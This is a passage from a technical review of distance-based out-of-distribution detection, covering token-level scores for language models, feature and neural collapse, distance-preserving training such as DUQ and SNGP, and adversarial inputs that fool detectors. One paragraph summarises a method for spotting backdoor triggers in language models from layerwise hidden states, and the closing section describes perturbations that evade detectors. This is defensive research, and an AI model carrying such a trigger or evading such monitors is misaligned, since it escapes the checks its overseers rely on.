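A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer outputs one vector per token, called a hidden state, so a detector has to choose or combine tokens as well as layers. In models that write text from left to right, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text.

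Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged the final layer's hidden states over all tokens, separately for the input text and the output text, in models for summarizing and translating. These tasks have no classes, so a single Gaussian describes all the familiar texts. They fitted RMD's background Gaussian to a broad collection of web text, because fitting it to the same familiar texts would make the class distance and the background distance identical and the score always zero.

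The summarization model was trained on BBC news articles. The table gives AUROCs for other kinds of text. Perplexity, the usual confidence measure for language models, is low when the model assigns high probability to the words it generates.

| OOD text | Perplexity | Input, plain | Input, RMD | Output, plain | Output, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
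| Articles from 38 publishers | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than chance, so the model was more confident on unfamiliar articles than on familiar ones. A common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The output's hidden states were much more useful than the input's for detecting these articles, possibly because bad summaries look very different from the reference summaries.

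In English-to-French translation, the input RMD reached about 96% on software texts and on the Koran, but only 38.9% on legal texts. The legal texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated them well, so accepting them did little harm.

Ren, Luo and colleagues also asked people to rate the summaries. On BBC articles alone, the output RMD hardly predicted the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.05 against 0.26 for perplexity. When they added unfamiliar texts, the correlation was 0.39 for RMD, 0.30 for perplexity and 0.42 for the two combined. Distance from the training data helps predict poor output mainly when some inputs are unfamiliar.

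A single Gaussian can also miss an unfamiliar input that falls between clusters of familiar ones, as happened with the lorry between two clusters of horses. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the features of translation models form several clusters, with the overall mean between them.

### Scoring each token

Averaging the hidden states of a text loses information in the same way as averaging over image positions. Let h₁, …, h_T be the hidden states of a text's T tokens, whitened and measured from the training mean, and let h̄ be their average. Then

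average of |h_i|² = |h̄|² + average of |h_i − h̄|²

The left-hand side is the average squared distance of the tokens. The first term on the right is the squared distance of their average, and the second is the spread of the tokens around that average. If two tokens deviate by 3 and −3 along the same axis, their average deviates by 0, but their average squared distance is 9.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using distances to predict poor answers, rather than to detect OOD inputs. The first averages the hidden states and then computes a distance, as defined in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024). The second computes a distance for each token and then averages the distances. The comparison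 used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets of questions and texts to summarize. The first method mostly did no better than rejecting answers at random, and the second did better on nearly every dataset.

The token-level score usually worked best in the middle layers. Fitting the mean and covariance matrix only to tokens from good answers clearly improved the results, because a model's ordinary output includes many errors.

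Recent papers differ in which tokens and layers they use. *LPDS* (2026) measures how far a response lies from correct responses to variants of the same problem. It averages the hidden states about two-thirds of the way through the model, a depth chosen after initial experiments. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses the last layer of models that control robots, and finds that computing a separate distance for each token position works better.

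*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It takes the change in the last token's hidden state from each layer to the next and divides each feature's deviation by that feature's standard deviation. The signal appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, so the method monitors every layer and combines the scores using a Ledoit–Wolf covariance estimate.

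Vazhentsev and colleagues instead learned how to combine the layers, as Lee and colleagues had done for images. They reduced the scores of all layers to ten principal components, then trained a linear regression to predict the quality of an answer from these components and the probability the model gave to its own answer. They measured success on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers in random order and 1 means rejecting the worst first. With Llama and token-level RMD, the regression scored 0.82 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, compared with 0.41 for the answer's probability alone.

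That regression had been trained on other MMLU questions with known answers. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it only on other datasets, its score on MMLU fell to 0.68. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below the 0.28 scored by the answer's probability, which needs no training. A looser combination of the regression and that probability fell only from 0.31 to 0.28.

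## When the network places unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones

Every score described so far depends on an input only through the features that the network computes for it. If the network maps an OOD input, such as a lorry, to the same features as a familiar input, such as a horse, both get the same score, whichever distance the detector uses. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this failure feature collapse.

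### A feature map that drops a coordinate

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the problem using inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which are independent standard Gaussian variables. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a few flipped labels, so the best classifier ignores x₂. Suppose the network's only feature is z = x₁. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) both have z = 1, so any score computed from z is the same for both, even though the second input's x₂ is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean.

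This proof holds for any S, including the Mahalanobis distance, RMD, nearest neighbours and softmax confidence. If OOD inputs differ from familiar ones only in x₂, both groups have the same distribution of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 50%.

Shrinking a coordinate does less harm than dropping it. Suppose the features are x₁ and x₂/1000, so the second feature has variance 10⁻⁶. The input (1, 1000) has features (1, 1), and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean is 1 + 1²/10⁻⁶ = 1,000,001, the same as in the original coordinates. Its squared Euclidean distance in feature space is only 2. The Mahalanobis distance can therefore recover a signal that training has shrunk, as long as the detector can estimate and invert the tiny variance. Adding a ridge term of 0.01 to the covariance matrix reduces the squared Mahalanobis distance to about 101.

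Ignoring x₂ is sometimes correct. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that a wildly abnormal medical measurement should raise an alarm, but the temperature on a distant planet should not. The labels don't indicate which case applies, because x₂ is irrelevant to them in both.

### Why classification training discards information

A classifier's training loss depends only on how well it predicts the labels. Training usually adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so responding to anything else has a cost and no benefit. Yang and colleagues work this out for a linear network. Each input is

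x = y·a + s

where y is the label, +1 or −1, a is a fixed direction, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The features are z = Ax, and training minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty on the squared entries of A and of the classifier's weights. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving the predictions. The best A therefore responds only to a, and a shift perpendicular to a leaves the features unchanged. (This requires the variation perpendicular to a to be independent of the variation along it. Otherwise the network could use one to cancel noise in the other.)

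Real networks are far from this limit. Kamoi and Kobayashi detected images of house numbers through directions that the classifier hardly used, so training had not removed those directions.

### Neural collapse

The neural collapse that Papyan and colleagues observed in training features is a related pattern. As *MahaVar* sets out, it has four parts:

1. The variation within each class shrinks towards zero.
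2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out evenly. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1).
3. The classifier's weights for each class point in the direction of that class's mean.
4. The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees. The even arrangement of K classes needs at least K − 1 dimensions, so a ViT-B with 768 features cannot form it for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

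Making classes more compact can make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect. Suppose the means for horses and sheep are 10 units apart, each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a donkey lands halfway between the means, 5 standard deviations from each. If further training reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the donkey stays where it is, it will be 50 standard deviations from each mean. But if the same training also moves the donkey in among the sheep, its distance from the sheep mean will be typical of a sheep. The features of the horses and sheep are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which has happened by measuring how compact the classes are.

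Both effects appeared when Yang and colleagues trained their small DINOv2 model to classify images from a single domain. Averaged over eight collections, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC for detecting images from other domains fell from 99.6% to 91.4%, while its AUROC for detecting held-out classes from the same domain rose from 62.3% to 72.7%.

### Centre loss

Centre loss is a term added to the classification loss to make classes compact. It is a multiple of the squared distance between each feature vector and its class centre. Ray expected it to improve detection but concluded that it makes detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, centre loss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them from 2.5 to 7.5, and raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%. Removing it raised the average AUROC from 93.7% to 94.8%, with gains of 2.1 points on house numbers, 1.2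 on CIFAR-100 classes and 0.2 on noise.

The evidence of harm is weak, because Ray trained the version without centre loss only once. Over five runs with centre loss, the average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so the difference of 1.2 points is about half the range across those runs. A small network produces the final score, so it is also hard to attribute the difference to the Mahalanobis distance.

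Ray suggests that very compact features squeeze the space between classes and make the covariance matrix nearly singular. But compactness alone cannot explain worse detection. If centre loss shrank every deviation from the class means by the same factor and left OOD features in place, the OOD features' Mahalanobis distances would grow. Detection gets worse only if OOD features also move towards the classes, or if numerical errors dominate.

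### Training on a single domain

Yang and colleagues argue that collapse is worst when all training classes come from one domain. In what they call domain-sensitivity collapse, most of the variance is confined to the class subspace, so the features hardly respond to a change of domain.

Their main theorem concerns nearest-neighbour scores that use Euclidean distance. Suppose the features of both familiar and OOD inputs have an average squared length of at most τ² outside the class subspace, and the two groups differ by at most ε inside it. The theorem then bounds the difference between their score distributions by ε + 4τ². The proof's first step gives a term proportional to τ, which is larger than τ² when τ is small, but the two score distributions are still nearly the same when ε and τ are both tiny.

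The argument is much weaker for the Mahalanobis distance. Yang and colleagues note that, with a ridge term λ, the component outside the class subspace contributes at most its squared length divided by λ. That limit can still be very large if λ is small, as it was for the shrunken coordinate above.

The measurements show the same gap between theory and practice. The table gives results for the Mahalanobis score on ResNet-50 networks. The third column is the share of total variance that lies within classes, so a low value means strong collapse. The last two columns give the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of images from other domains. The final column uses a remedy described below.

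| Collection | Training classes | Variance within classes | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Food | 67 | 2.0% | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Clothing | 7 | 2.8% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 7.2% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 65.1% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Waste | 6 | 77.2% | 14.5% | 17.9% |
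| Rocks | 5 | 89.5% | 46.5% | 33.9% |

Stronger collapse did not mean worse detection. The kidney images show severe collapse but very few false alarms, while the rock images show little collapse but many false alarms. The two worst results, for food and rocks, probably have other causes. Their classifiers were the least accurate of the eight, at 53% for food and 67% for rocks. The rock collection also has only 1,245 training images for 2,048 features, so its covariance matrix cannot be inverted without a ridge term.

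The remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen DINOv2 model as a teacher:

1. Compute the teacher's features for the training images, and their class means.
2. Remove from each feature vector the part that lies along the differences between class means. The remainder describes style, texture and other variation within classes.
3. Train the new network to classify the images and also, through a small extra network, to predict the direction of this remainder.
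4. Discard the teacher and the extra network after training.

The new network can no longer drop all the information unrelated to the labels, because it needs some of it to match the teacher. False alarms fell on all five collections with the strongest collapse, which supports the theory better than the ordinary training results do. The small increases for yoga poses and waste are well within the variation between training splits.

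Yang and colleagues report that the average false-alarm rate fell from 25.6% to 13.9%, but the eight results in the table average 22.5% and 15.6%, a smaller drop. For held-out classes from the same domain, they report a fall from 70.1% to 59.1%, but the separate results average 68.4% and 63.2%. When the new network was itself a DINOv2 model, the reported rate on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Contrastive training with labels had a rate of 32.0%, worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a teacher that already responds to the relevant changes, and general image models may not do so for specialized instruments.

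### Using the distances to all classes

Besides the distance to the nearest class, *MahaVar* uses the distances to the other classes, on features of length one:

OOD score = smallest D_k² − α · (variance of D_k² over the classes)

Under neural collapse, a familiar input is close to one class mean and equally far from the rest. If one squared distance is 0 and the other K − 1 all equal c, the variance of the K squared distances is c²(K − 1)/K². With ten classes and c = 100, the variance is 900. An input equally far from all ten means has a variance of zero, so the second term makes it look less familiar.

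The theory, which uses Euclidean distance, shows what the variance measures. Let z be a feature vector measured from the overall mean, R the length of each class mean, and z∥ the part of z inside the class subspace. If the class means are evenly spread, the variance of the squared distances is

4R²‖z∥‖² / (K − 1)

For vectors of equal length, a low variance therefore means that more of the vector lies outside the class subspace. On average, familiar images had the larger part inside the subspace in all 22 combinations of network and data set with at least as many features as classes. But an OOD input that the network maps onto a class mean has the same distances as a familiar input mapped there, so the extra term cannot detect a complete collapse.

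The table compares FPR95 with that of Mahalanobis++, which uses only the first term. The ImageNet figures are averages over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B.

| Training data and OOD data | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, NINCO | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| ImageNet, iNaturalist | 22.2% | 16.1% |
| ImageNet, Textures | 35.3% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, average of six sets | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100, average of six sets | 70.3% | 68.0% |

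The variance is useful only as an addition, because alone it reaches an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. Adding it raised the AUROC by 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but by only 0.3 on ViT-B, which has too few features for its means to be evenly spread. This fits the theory, though the evidence covers only three networks. The weight α is tuned on OOD validation images, and too large a value worsens detection. A ratio version without α did slightly better on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0% against 41.3%, so the gain on that network does not depend on tuning α.

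### Training the network to preserve distances

Another approach tries to prevent collapse during training. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, state the goal as a two-sided Lipschitz condition. For any two inputs x and x′ with features z and z′,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

with L₁ above zero. The lower bound means that clearly different inputs must have different features. It rules out the dropped coordinate, where inputs 1,000 units apart had identical features. The upper bound means that a slight change to the input cannot change the features greatly.

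DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with distances to learned class centres e_k. The network's output for class k is

exp(−‖W_k z − e_k‖² / (2nσ²))

where W_k is a learned matrix, n is the number of entries in e_k, and σ sets how quickly the output falls with distance. The centres follow a running average of their class's features. A low output for every class marks the input as unfamiliar. Training also includes a gradient penalty: it measures how fast the sum of the outputs changes as the input changes, and penalizes a squared rate above or below 1. A penalty on high rates alone did not prevent collapse in a two-dimensional test.

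With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as OOD data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 90.6%, so part of the gain only made up for DUQ's lower score without the penalty. An ensemble of five networks had an AUROC of 93.3%.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), the method of Liu and colleagues, relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. If g multiplies distances by at most c < 1, then by the triangle inequality the whole block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These bounds loosen quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, eight blocks can shrink a distance to 1/256 or stretch it 26-fold.

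SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty at a point depends on how close the training points are. To make this affordable, Liu and colleagues pass the features through random cosine functions, giving a vector Φ, and approximate the variance of each class's logit by

Φᵀ (I + weighted sum of Φ_i Φ_iᵀ over the training data)⁻¹ Φ

This has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin with a ridge term. They report that SNGP is competitive with ensembles on CIFAR images and on user requests. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of the method, adds that SNGP also works with ensembles and data augmentation.

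DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) is closest to the original Mahalanobis score. As *probly* (2026) describes it, DDU trains a residual network with spectral normalization, fits a Gaussian to each class's features, and treats inputs with low density as unfamiliar. It separately measures ambiguity between classes, using the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

### What the Lipschitz condition can explain

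For images, the lower bound cannot hold everywhere, because a CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values and no continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 512 features can keep all inputs apart. Liu and colleagues answer that the condition should apply to a meaningful distance between real images, which occupy far fewer dimensions. But spectral normalization limits changes relative to the raw colour values, and the distance between those values is a poor measure of how much the content differs. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.1 moves a CIFAR picture by 5.5 units, while changing a 5-by-5 patch by 0.5 moves it by only 4.3. A network that preserved these distances would respond more to faint noise than to a small foreign object.

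It is also unclear whether DUQ's gradient penalty raised AUROC by preserving distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty controls only one direction at each input. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has gradient (1, 0), whose squared length is exactly the target of 1, but it ignores x₂. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty and still map different inputs to the same features.

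DUQ was also hard to scale. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), it at first failed to reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalization. With careful tuning, DUQ then reached an AUROC of 88.7% on house numbers, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, compared with 89.6% and 1.6 points for DDU. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead replaces DUQ's feature extractor with a network that satisfies the two-sided condition by construction, though pixel distance may still be the wrong distance to preserve.

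The constraint is also not necessary for good results. The fine-tuned ViT that reached 94.4% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was extensively pre-trained but did not use it.

### Inputs altered on purpose

With feature collapse, large changes to an input can barely move its features. Adversarial inputs exploit the opposite weakness, where tiny changes move the features a long way. In the 2018 paper *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues presented the Mahalanobis score as a defence against adversarial inputs. They altered test images with four published attacks that mislead a classifier, then tried to tell the altered images from the originals. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, their full method reached AUROCs of 91.6% to 99.9% when they fitted the layer weights on examples of the same attack.

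Detection often carried over to new attacks, but not reliably. With its weights fitted on the simplest attack alone, the detector had AUROCs of 98.9%, 93.9% and 78.1% on the other three. For a ResNet trained on house numbers, the AUROC on one attack fell from 95.7% to 72.2% when the detector was fitted without examples of that attack.

Those attacks aimed to change the classifier's answer. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the detector's score instead. He used a large ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with 128 CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, and changed each colour value by at most 1/255 of the full range, which is too little to notice. The last row uses CLIP, which compares each image with the names of familiar and unfamiliar classes.

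| Score | AUROC, original images | AUROC, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| RMD | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

With every score except RMD, the altered OOD images tended to score as more familiar than real CIFAR-100 images. Conversely, a slightly altered picture of a crab, a familiar class, got the score of a typical OOD image.

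High dimension helps explain why such small changes are enough. The ViT's input has about 442,000 colour values. If a score were a weighted sum of them with weights of equal size, small random changes would mostly cancel, while changes of the same size that all pushed the score in one direction would move it about 665 times as far. Average performance on natural images does not reveal this sensitivity, because natural variation rarely pushes the score in one direction across so many values.

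Fort found that detection became more robust when he used RMD, averaged the scores of several models, or lowered the image resolution. RMD's advantage is consistent with its cancelling many feature directions, which leaves an attacker fewer to exploit. But he tested all scores under one fixed form of attack, so RMD's 71.8% may not hold against a stronger one.

A distance score protects reasonably well against accidents, such as a new camera or an unexpected object, but only weakly against people trying to evade it. High AUROCs on known attacks do not show that a system is secure, because an attacker can choose inputs after the defender has fixed the detector. A security test has to include attempts to fool the detector itself, both by making unfamiliar inputs look familiar and by making familiar inputs look unfamiliar, since the latter can flood human reviewers with false alarms.
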